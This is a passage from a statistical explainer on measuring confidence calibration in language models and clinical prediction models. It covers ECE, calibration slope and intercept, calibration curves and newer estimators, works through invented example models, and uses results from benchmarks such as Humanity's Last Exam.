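A likely explanation is that the scoring program leaves out one group of answers but still divides by the total number. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the official settings as p = 2, which makes the program square the gaps, and β = 100, described as a smoothing parameter. If β is really the number of answers per group, omitting one group from 2,500 answers would multiply a uniform error by √0.96. This would reduce o1's 85 to 83, the published value.

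This arithmetic fits o1 but doesn't settle the matter, and it fits o3 less well. Han and colleagues describe o3's confidence as spread almost evenly over the scale and not strongly related to accuracy. If o3's accuracy was about 20% at every confidence level, the gap between its confidence and accuracy ran from about −20 to +80 points. The RMS error should then be around 45, and omitting the most confident group would lower it only to 42. Either accuracy rose with confidence more than the plot suggests, or something else lowers the published figure.

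### A lower error with the same confidence

Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If it gets 10% of the questions right, its RMS error and ECE are both 80 points. If a later version gets 50% right while still stating 90%, both errors fall to 40 points. The O:E ratio also improves, from 0.11 to 0.56, and the intercept from −4.39 to −2.20, so the clinical measures, like the ECE, can't distinguish better answers from better confidence.

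Han and colleagues also tested the OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. The o1 model got 96.4% right with an average confidence of 100%, and its calibration error was 4. On HLE, its average confidence was 93% and its calibration error was 83. The error was smaller on GSM8K because o1 was nearly always right, even though its confidence was higher. Some of the GSM8K error probably came from faulty answer keys or faulty judging, which Han and colleagues consider the main reason that models don't reach 100% on that test.

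The o3 model had the lowest calibration error of the four on HLE but the highest on GSM8K. It got 96.7% of GSM8K questions right with an average confidence of 84%, so it was underconfident by about 13 points. Its published calibration error was 24. By the rule above, the mean gap accounts for only about 28% of the squared error, and variation between groups accounts for the rest. When the researchers also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, while its accuracy barely changed.

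Another check by Han and colleagues shows how much the error on HLE depends on average confidence. They replaced each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. This cut o1's error from 83 to 45, even though the random numbers contained no information about which answers were right. The error fell because the random numbers average 50, which is much closer to o1's accuracy of 8% than its own average confidence was. For o3, the random numbers gave an error of 36, hardly different from the model's own 34.

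Newer models have lower calibration errors on HLE, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from changes in confidence rather than higher accuracy. In late November 2026, the leading entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The ten least accurate entries all had calibration errors of at least 76.

The leaderboard does not list average confidence, but its figures set an upper limit on it. The mean gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus that error. The published errors tend to be too low, so the true limit may be a few points higher. For the four models in the table above, accuracy plus published error was one to three points below the average confidence that Han and colleagues reported.

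The next table applies this to older and newer models. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the organisers' article. The online encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* names three of the other models in its copy of Scale's May 2026 results.

| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Approximate ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
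| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second entry, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Leading entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

From GPT-4o to the leading entry, the error fell by 50 points and accuracy rose by 52, while the upper limit on average confidence hardly changed. The whole drop in error could therefore have come from better answers, and the newest model may have stated about the same confidence as GPT-4o.

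The second entry is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its error is 20, compared with 51 for Gemini, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Even allowing for the published errors running low, its average confidence can hardly have been much above 70%, well below what GPT-4o and o1 stated.

Gemini's error of 51 probably means that the model stated about 97% on nearly every answer, but the error alone doesn't establish this. A model with the same accuracy that stated 0% on a random half of its answers and 100% on the other half would have an error of 50, even though its average confidence would differ from its accuracy by less than four points. Such a model is improbable, but ruling it out would require publishing the average confidence as well.

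Model accuracy keeps rising, and Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the organisers released in September 2026. A model with that accuracy could state 95% confidence on every question and still have a calibration error of only about 15 percentage points.

### Wrong answer keys

All these measures depend on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, the test counts a correct answer as a mistake, and a model that was rightly confident looks overconfident.

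FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

Suppose 30% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and wrong answers rarely match a wrong key. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 60% of the questions right would score only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so it would appear overconfident by 18 points. A model that knew every answer and always stated 100% would score 70% and appear overconfident by 30 points. Wrong keys therefore distort the mean gap most for the most accurate models. The O:E ratio would be 0.70 in both cases, because the wrong keys remove the same fraction of correct answers.

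Zhai and colleagues measured this effect on the whole benchmark. Experts checked the 2,500 questions, using model answers as supporting evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The researchers then ran eight models on the original and corrected versions of the text questions. Their main results table covers seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Error, original | Error, corrected |
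|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |

GPT-5.2's calibration error fell by nine points, a fifth of the total, when only the test changed. Across the seven models in the main table, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10. The sum of accuracy and error changed by at most 1.5 points for any model, as one would expect if average confidence stayed the same. Zhai and colleagues found that average confidence barely changed on the full set.

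The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer they had corrected, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. More than half of its apparent miscalibration on those questions came from errors in the questions or their answers.

Faulty wording modestly lowered the models' confidence. Repairing it raised average confidence by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. When a question is sound but its answer key is wrong, the question contains no sign of the error.

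The corrected figures may be somewhat too favourable, because the checkers compared the keys with answers from leading models and so were more likely to notice a wrong key when it disagreed with those models. Experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Even after the corrections, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 36 and Gemini 3 Pro had 49, so wrong keys account for only part of the miscalibration on HLE.

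The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they update with corrections from the community. In its September 2026 release, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs presents HLE-Rolling as a replacement for the original exam once models reach the highest score that the original's faulty questions allow. For an overconfident model, correcting an answer key tends to raise accuracy and lower the calibration error, while using harder questions tends to do the reverse. Anyone comparing calibration errors between versions therefore needs the average confidence on each, or a change in the questions will look like a change in the model.

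## Whether confidence is too extreme or too timid

Two of the invented models, B and C, are right on average but need opposite corrections. The calibration slope, which should be 1, distinguishes them. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too timid.

### Cox's regression

The slope goes back to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who wanted to check stated probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes. Stevens and Poppe (2019) point out in *Validation of clinical prediction models* that Cox called the slope a measure of "spread" and did not use the word calibration.

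The analyst fits a logistic regression with a single predictor, the log-odds of the stated probability:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1, because the equation then leaves every stated probability unchanged.

When a model uses only two confidence levels, the slope can be calculated by hand because the fitted line runs through both points. Model B was right 45% of the time when it stated 35% confidence and 55% of the time when it stated 65%. In log-odds, its confidences are 1.24 apart and its accuracies are 0.40 apart, so the slope is 0.40/1.24 = 0.32. Model C was right 35% of the time when it stated 45% confidence and 65% of the time when it stated 55%. Its confidences are 0.40 apart and its accuracies are 1.24 apart, so the slope is 3.08.

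Model A is ten points overconfident at both levels, so the distances are equal and the slope is 1.00. Model D also has a slope of 1.00, although it is off by ten points at all three of its confidence levels. Its confidence is ten points too low at 30% and at 70%, which raises both ends of the line equally and doesn't tilt it. At the middle level its confidence is ten points too high, which lowers the line again.

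### Two intercepts with one name

Cox's regression estimates an intercept along with the slope. The calibration intercept is a different quantity, estimated with the slope fixed at 1. The documentation of the R package CalibrationCurves gives the two intercepts different symbols and uses the name "calibration intercept" only for the second.

The distinction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a fifth model, Model E, states 90% confidence on 500 answers and 99% on another 500. It gets 80% of the first group and 90% of the second right, so it is overconfident by 9.5 points on average.

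| Model | Slope | Intercept with the slope free | Intercept with the slope fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.08 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.34 | +0.64 | −1.19 |

The calibration intercept of −1.19 correctly shows that Model E is overconfident. The other intercept is +0.64, and anyone who mistook it for the calibration intercept would call the model underconfident. The +0.64 is the log-odds of a right answer when the stated confidence is 50%, since 50% has log-odds of 0. It implies that Model E would be right about 65% of the time at that confidence, but this is an extrapolation because all of its stated confidences were 90% or higher.

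The two intercepts agree when the slope is 1. They also agree for Models B and C, but only because those models' confidences and accuracies lie symmetrically around 50%.

Model E also shows that the slope and the average can be hard to separate when a language model uses only high confidences. Model B is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom, which is the usual pattern when probabilities are too extreme. Model E gives no low confidences, so it shows only overconfidence. Its gaps of nine and ten points are about the same size as Model A's, but its slope is 0.34 and Model A's is 1.00, because a ten-point gap is much larger in log-odds near 100% than near 50%.

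### Why medical models tend to be too extreme

Clinical prediction models often have slopes below 1 when researchers test them on new patients. Researchers usually suspect overfitting, which happens when a model is too complex for the amount of data used to fit it. Fitting picks out the patterns that best separate patients who had the event from those who did not, and some of those patterns are due to chance. If the few patients with an unusual blood value all happened to fall ill, the model will predict a high risk for the next patient with that value.

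An overfitted model's predictions still reflect chance patterns in the original data, even though those patterns don't recur in new patients. Suppose 60% of the variance in the model's predicted log-odds comes from real differences between patients and 40% comes from chance patterns. The predictions will then be more spread out than the patients' true risks, and the calibration slope in new patients will be roughly 0.6. Van Calster and colleagues describe the result as risk estimates that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

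Testing a logistic regression on the data used to fit it can't show whether its confidence is too extreme or too timid, because ordinary fitting makes the slope 1 and the average prediction correct on that data. Researchers therefore use methods that imitate testing on new patients. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports a slope of 1.005 on the model's own data. The slope fell to 0.896 after a correction based on refitting the model to random resamples of the children, and to 0.846 when each child's outcome was predicted from a model fitted to all the others. The study calls this acceptable, and the drop is modest, but the original 1.005 gave almost no information about how the model would perform elsewhere. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* notes that a slope obtained in this way can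 also be used to shrink future predictions.

A test at another hospital is harder to pass. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, in patients with stable chest pain. Its developers used data on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% had it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, even though the disease was more common there than in the development data. The calibration slope was 0.63.

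If the model gave one patient a risk of 80% and another 20%, the first patient's predicted odds were sixteen times the second's. With a slope of 0.63, the real ratio was about 16^0.63, or just under six. The model ranked the two patients correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. Overfitting may not be the only reason, since patients and measurements also differ between hospitals, and the slope doesn't separate these causes.

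### One system in two hospitals

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children. A language model reads a written account of the case and extracts facts such as temperature and the diameter of the appendix. A conventional machine-learning classifier then computes the risk from those facts, so the probabilities don't measure the language model's confidence.

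The researchers trained the classifier on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on 202 other patients from there and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. They generated the written accounts from tables of patient data, so they have not yet tested the system on real doctors' notes.

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.982 | 0.804 |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.096 |
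| Intercept | −2.94 | −0.06 |
| Slope | 1.11 | 0.51 |

The system was better calibrated, as measured by ECE, in the hospital it had never seen. The other two measures show that it failed differently in each hospital. In Regensburg, the spread of the predictions was about right, but they were far too high. A shift of −2.94 in log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 5%. The ECE was still only 0.167, probably because most predictions were close to 0% or 100%, where such a shift changes the percentage little. This overestimate is odd for a classifier trained on patients from the same hospital, and Bateni and Abdolali do not explain it.

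In Düsseldorf, the predictions were about twice as spread out in log-odds as they should have been. It is unclear whether they were also too high on average, because the paper reports an intercept of −0.06 without specifying whether the slope was fixed at 1 or estimated together with the intercept. If the slope was fixed, the average predicted risk was nearly right. If it was estimated, −0.06 means only that a predicted risk of 50% was nearly right, and a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of about 74%. Since 76% of the Düsseldorf patients had appendicitis, most predictions were probably above 50%, where the model would have overestimated risk. The two interpretations would call for different corrections.

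The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and chance can affect them considerably in samples of this size. In CalibrationCurves' worked example, a test on 500 simulated cases gives a slope of 0.82 with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.98. Even so, a fall from 1.11 to 0.51 is large.

### Forecasts that look timid next to a market

Researchers rarely report a calibration slope for language models, so the evidence on whether their confidence is too extreme or too timid is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from forecasting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, where language models estimate the probabilities of events traded on Kalshi, a prediction market. A contract on Kalshi pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%.

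Yang, Mahns and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with market prices for outcomes that did happen, in a sample of 100 questions. The models had seen the prices and a selection of news reports, and their forecasts were mostly near the market's but usually lower. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market price implied near certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went above the market price when it was around 50% to 60%, but it too stayed below the price when that was near 100%. The researchers call this pattern conservatism.

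That makes the models more timid than the market, but showing that they are too timid would require comparing their stated probabilities with how often events happened at each one. Looking only at events that happened can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster seem timid. Suppose a market prices half its contracts at 90% and the other half at 10%, and events happen at exactly those rates. A forecaster who can't tell the contracts apart gives them all 50%, which is also calibrated, since half the events happen. Nine in ten of the events that happen come from the 90% group, so the market's average price for them is 82%, compared with the forecaster's 50%. The gap comes from the forecaster's lack of information, which more extreme probabilities wouldn't fix.

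A simpler problem is that when the market probability is 99%, any model forecast more than one percentage point away must be lower.

The results on the full set of 1,367 events fit the idea that missing information explains part of the pattern. Llama 4 Scout had a slightly lower ECE than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Its probabilities were no less reliable by ECE, but they were worse at separating events that happened from those that did not. GPT-5 had a lower ECE than the market (0.042) and about the same Brier score (0.184). The market's prices may even have been too extreme, and GPT-5's less extreme ones justified. A calibration slope for each model and for the market would do much to settle this, and it can be computed from the same data as the ECE.

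### Hard questions and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

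Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from official US life tables, so they can compare the model's confidence with that probability instead of with individual deaths. The difficulty is clear from the question, because guessing within one year is hard and guessing within 20 years is easy.

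On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. In log-odds, the two actual probabilities are 4.7 apart, but the models' confidences are only 2.1 apart, a ratio of about 2.3. If we read this ratio as a calibration slope, it would mean that the models were far too timid.

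It is not a calibration slope, however, because the groups were formed by difficulty, whereas Cox's regression compares answers with different stated confidences. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same answers. For example, another invented model gets 80% of 500 easy questions right and 40% of 500 hard ones. It states a confidence of either 90% or 30%, and has only a rough sense of which questions are easy.

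| | Answers at 90% | Answers at 30% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 350 (280 right) | 150 (120 right) | 72% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 150 (60 right) | 350 (140 right) | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy at this confidence | 68% | 52% | | |

The model can correctly be described as timid or as much too extreme, depending on whether its answers are grouped by difficulty or by confidence. It looks timid when they are grouped by difficulty, because it is underconfident by eight points on easy questions and overconfident by eight on hard ones. When they are grouped by confidence, it is much too extreme, since answers at 90% confidence are right 68% of the time and answers at 30% are right 52% of the time, which gives a calibration slope of 0.22.

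The cause is random error in the confidence, which here affects three questions in ten. When an analyst groups the questions by difficulty, the errors average out within each group and pull its average confidence towards the middle. Grouping by confidence instead puts some questions with the wrong confidence in each group, which pulls the group's accuracy towards the middle. The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu explained in 1994 how such error can make people look overconfident and underconfident at the same time. The error acts like chance in an overfitted clinical model, although the language model's confidence has not been fitted to patient data.

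Grouping answers by confidence is the relevant approach for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because they see the 90% and usually don't know how hard the question is for the model. A researcher choosing a test does control difficulty, and this matters when interpreting results on Humanity's Last Exam. Its organisers selected questions that leading models got wrong, which tends to produce overconfidence even in a model whose confidence would be right on average over a broader set.

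The LifeEval results could be due to random error, or a model might be responding to difficulty consistently but too weakly, stating 40% whenever the actual probability is 20% and 60% whenever it is 80%. In the second case, the model would look timid under both groupings, with a slope well above 1. Michael and colleagues don't report slopes, but they give figures that help distinguish the two explanations.

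One study measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. A value of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the added difficulty warranted, and 1 means that it didn't change. The average was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and was practically the same for a one-year margin as for a twenty-year one. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

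A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the chat models' probabilities, sorted by confidence, were if anything slightly too extreme. They look extremely timid in the other direction, since confidence rose by only about 27 points when the achievable probability rose by 100. In a linear regression, the slopes in the two directions multiply to the square of the correlation, which was 0.48 here. The slope of achievable probability on confidence is therefore about 0.48²/0.27, or 0.86, where the target is 1. The six models differ so much that 0.86 is only an indication. For the reasoning models, the same calculation gives about 1.06, which is close to the target.

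Michael and colleagues acknowledge that LifeEval is an unusual test and that the models may have seen the life tables in training. The models they tested are also no longer the strongest, and the gap between the reasoning and chat models suggests that the results may not hold for newer ones.

### The slope alone does not measure calibration

Stevens and Poppe object to the name "calibration slope". They took a formula that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered formula overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but the slope stayed at 1.015 and so did not reflect the error. The same problem occurs with probabilities. Model A has a perfect slope of 1.00 even though all its confidences are ten points too high.

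They also reanalysed a study of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, that had used 12 datasets. The original researchers built a model on 11 of the datasets, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this until each dataset had served as the test. Across the 12 tests, the slope had almost no correlation with the ratio of expected to observed events (0.02), but a very strong one with discrimination (0.95). This makes sense because if the predictors separate patients less well in a new population, the AUROC falls and the old spread of predictions becomes too wide.

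Doubling every log-odds a model produces halves the slope but leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the slope measures more than discrimination.

Many researchers treat the slope as a complete test of calibration. Stevens and Poppe looked at 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope" and found that 17 reported the slope as their only measure of calibration. Only nine also gave the intercept. They would like to rename the slope "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", though they concede that the old name is well established. They mainly recommend never reporting the slope or the intercept alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* likewise recommends reporting the slope together with calibration-in-the-large and the ratio of observed to expected events, all with confidence intervals.

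Even that combination can miss a serious problem. Model D has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and a ratio of 1, but it is wrong by ten points everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues likewise warn that a clinical model with a good intercept and slope may still predict risks that don't match event rates at each level.

### Confidences of 100%

A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to substitute another value. The slope, like the calibration intercept, can depend heavily on the value chosen.

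Suppose Model E had stated 100% instead of 99% on its second 500 answers and had still got 90% of them right. If the analyst replaces 100% with 99%, the slope is 0.34, as before. With 99.9% it is 0.17, and with 99.99% it is 0.12. The answers, the stated confidences, the mean gap of ten points and the ECE of 0.10 are the same in all three cases. An analyst can produce any slope between 0 and 0.34 by changing the substitute.

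All of these slopes are far below 1, so Model E is too extreme whichever substitute value is used. A comparison between two models might depend on that value, especially if one model states 100% much more often than the other. A paper that reports a slope for stated confidence should therefore give the substitute value and the share of answers it affected, and should repeat the calculation with a different value. Reporting the accuracy of the 100% answers separately also helps. Michael and colleagues do something similar for the ECE by putting confidences of exactly 100% in their own group.

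Token probabilities are rarely exactly 100%, but they can be close enough to cause the same problem. An answer with a probability of 99.9999% has log-odds of 13.8, and a few hundred such answers can largely determine the slope.

### A different slope with the same name

One way to avoid infinite log-odds is to use the probabilities themselves. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared nine ways of estimating the uncertainty of a small language model that classifies sentences as simple or complex. They calculated their "calibration slope" with a linear regression of correctness on confidence.

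For confidences near the middle of the scale, the linear slope is almost the same as Cox's. It is 1.00, 0.33, 3.00 and 1.00 for Models A to D. The two slopes can differ widely near the top of the scale. Model E is right 80% of the time when it states 90% and 90% of the time when it states 100%. Its accuracy and confidence both rise by ten points, so its linear slope is exactly 1, and 100% does not have to be replaced with a lower number. Cox's slope, which does require a replacement, is at most 0.34. The linear slope treats the two ten-point gaps between confidence and accuracy as equal, but on the log-odds scale, being wrong 10% of the time at a stated 100% is a much larger error than being wrong 20% of the time at a stated 90%.

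Khallaf and Sharoff's slopes, like Stevens and Poppe's, tended to rise with discrimination. In all five languages for which they compared the measures, the rank correlation between slope and AUROC across methods was between 0.31 and 0.59. The ECE was almost unrelated to the AUROC.

In their summary of the measures, they also describe a slope below 1 as underconfident and a slope above 1 as overconfident, which conflicts with clinical usage. In medicine, a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, which usually goes with overconfidence in a model that mostly states high confidence. Two of their methods, which measure how much the model's output changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off, had slopes of 0.75 and 0.72 in English. These methods are underconfident by their definition, but a clinical statistician would conclude from the same slopes that the confidences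 vary too much.

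## Calibration curves and how many answers they need

The hypothetical Model D has the same calibration intercept and slope as a perfectly calibrated model, although its confidence is off by ten points at every level it uses. The intercept and slope describe a straight line on the log-odds scale, and Model D's errors curve around the correct line and cancel out in the fit. An analyst needs a flexible calibration curve to see the bend, because it estimates how often answers are right at each confidence level without assuming a straight line.

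### How to fit and read a curve

The equation has the same outcome and predictor as Cox's regression, but with a smooth function s in place of the straight line:

log-odds of the outcome = s(log-odds of the stated probability)

Restricted cubic splines fit this equation directly. The curve is made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at a few chosen points, called knots, and is straight beyond the outermost knots. Loess, the other common smoother, works on the probability scale, one point at a time. To find the curve's height at 60%, it takes the answers with confidences nearest to 60%, often as many as three-quarters of the total. It then fits a small regression to those answers, giving the nearest ones the most weight.

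With more knots, or a smaller share of the answers used at each point, the curve can follow more real bends but also more chance wiggles. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots for Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, use a statistical test to choose between three, four and five knots. The result still depends on the choice of smoother, much as the ECE depends on how the answers are grouped.

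A spline with three knots has just enough flexibility to pass through all three of Model D's points. On a plot of accuracy against confidence, the diagonal represents perfect calibration. Model D's curve starts above the diagonal, where the model is underconfident (40% right at 30% confidence), drops below it, where the model is overconfident (40% right at 50%), and ends above it again (80% right at 70%).

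A good plot also has a confidence band around the curve and a histogram of the predictions underneath. In the worked example that comes with CalibrationCurves, the curve is at 5% for a predicted probability of 0.6%, but the 95% band runs from 0% to 18%, so the data there are compatible with both good calibration and serious underestimation. The histogram shows how many cases support each part of the curve.

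Doctors might use the IDIOM model in patients with iron deficiency anaemia, which can be a sign of cancer in the digestive tract. The model estimates the risk of such a cancer from age, sex and two blood measurements. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* (Almilaji, Webb and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,591 patients from Oxford and Sheffield, 122 of whom had cancer. The average predicted risk was 7.6% and the actual rate was 7.7%. The intercept was 0.01 and the slope was 0.84 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.07), so neither clearly differed from its target. The curve followed the diagonal up to a risk of about 17% and then fell below it. At a predicted risk of 30%, about 20% of patients had cancer.

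The curve was good for predicted risks below 17.5%, which covered about 92% of the patients. The poor stretch above that is based on roughly 130 people, too few to determine its shape. It also has little practical effect on how the model sorts patients, because the highest risk group starts at about 8% and a patient belongs in it whether the true risk is 20% or 30%.

### One number from a curve

The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the predictions and the curve. Analysts can also report the median distance (E50), the 90th percentile (E90) and the largest distance (Emax). In the CalibrationCurves example, the ICI is 4.7 percentage points and Emax is 8.3.

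Comparing the ICI with E50 and E90 shows whether the error is spread evenly across answers. Suppose a language model is off by 2 points on 850 answers and by 30 points on the other 150. Its ICI is 0.062, its E50 is 0.02 and its E90 is 0.30. If it were off by 6.2 points on every answer, all three would be 0.062.

All of these indices are 0.10 for Models A, B, C and D, because each model is off by ten points on every answer.

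### Measuring the error without groups

The smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, removes the boundaries between groups. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe the calculation. Each answer has an error equal to its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence. The method spreads each error over nearby confidences with a bell-shaped curve K, adds the spread-out errors together, and takes the absolute value of the sum at every point t on the scale:

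smooth ECE = (1/n) ∫ |Σ K(t − confidence) × (outcome − confidence)| dt

The method sets the width of the bell automatically, by finding the width that equals the smooth ECE it produces. Opposite errors cancel if they are close together relative to that width, so Model C, whose opposite errors are only ten points apart, gets a lower value (0.06) than Model A (0.10).

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, instead uses some of the answers to find the direction of the error and the rest to measure its size. It divides the answers into five parts and uses four of them to train a small model, by default a set of decision trees, to predict accuracy from confidence. For each answer in the fifth part, it keeps only the direction of that prediction, which is +1 if the stated confidence looks too low and −1 if it looks too high. After each part has had its turn,

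V-ECE = average of direction × (outcome − confidence)

If the trees find the right direction at all three of Model D's confidence levels, the estimate is 0.10 apart from chance. If they wrongly judge the 70% answers to be overconfident, those answers contribute −0.025 instead of +0.025, and the estimate falls to 0.05. A wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE does not exceed the true error on average. (Berta and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which weakens this guarantee slightly.)

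They compared estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, none of which was a language model. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error. The ordinary ECE with 15 groups was too high in 88% of the tests, the smooth ECE in 87% and V-ECE in 27%. The median estimate was 1.33 times the true error for the ordinary ECE, 1.43 times for the smooth ECE and 0.84 times for V-ECE. The true errors were small, with a median of 0.012, so chance had a large relative effect.

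V-ECE can also split the error into overconfident and underconfident parts, but when confidence is below 50%, the labels are the reverse of what a chatbot's user would expect. Berta and colleagues treat a 35% probability of being right as a 65% probability of being wrong. If 45% of such answers turn out right, only 55% are wrong, so they count the prediction as overconfident, while a user who saw "35% confident" would call it underconfident.

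| Model | Smooth ECE | V-ECE, overconfident part | V-ECE, underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These values assume that V-ECE gets every direction right. Model D's two parts leave out its answers at 50%, which favour neither outcome. Like the calibration slope, the split separates B from C because it detects probabilities that are too far from 50% or too close to it. But it divides Model A's error evenly, although A's confidence is too high on every answer. A split by whether confidence is above or below accuracy suits language models better. The same mathematics allows it, and it would put all of Model A's error in the overconfident part.

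Calibration can also be assessed without smoothing. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, sort the cases from the lowest prediction to the highest, keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, and divide it by the number of cases. For a calibrated model, the result stays near zero throughout. Model A's falls steadily to −0.10. Model B's rises to +0.05 and returns to zero, while Model C's falls to −0.05 and returns to zero. Model D's rises to +0.025, falls to −0.025 and returns to zero. The four paths differ, but alternating errors like D's partly offset each other and are easy to overlook.

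### When the confidence is usually 95 or 100

Smooth curves suit predictions spread over the scale, as clinical regression predictions usually are. But the confidence that language models state clusters on a few round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions.

A smoother hides the gaps between the confidence values a model states. Model D's spline dips to about 36% accuracy near a confidence of 41%, a value Model D never states. The dip appears only because the cubic pieces have to join smoothly. The confidence band doesn't show this problem because it is calculated on the assumption that the spline has the right shape.

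Splines can also fail outright. Analysts often place three knots at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the predictions. For Gemini, the last two knots would both be at 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. Sadatsafavi and Petkau's method assumes that no two predictions are equal and that none is 0% or 100%. When many answers have the same confidence, the path of the running total depends on the arbitrary order of those answers, so only the total at the end of each group of tied answers is meaningful.

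For stated confidence, a better plot has one dot for each value the model used. The dot's height shows the accuracy at that value, with a 95% interval around it, and a bar underneath shows the number of answers. No line should join the dots. Rare values can share a dot if the label gives their range.

Some results are easy to understand without a curve. GPT-5.2, for example, stated a confidence of 95 on about 408 of the 1,000 MMLU questions and got 89% of those right. The 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly 86% to 92%, so the model was overconfident at that value. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers for which it stated 100, averaged over three question sets.

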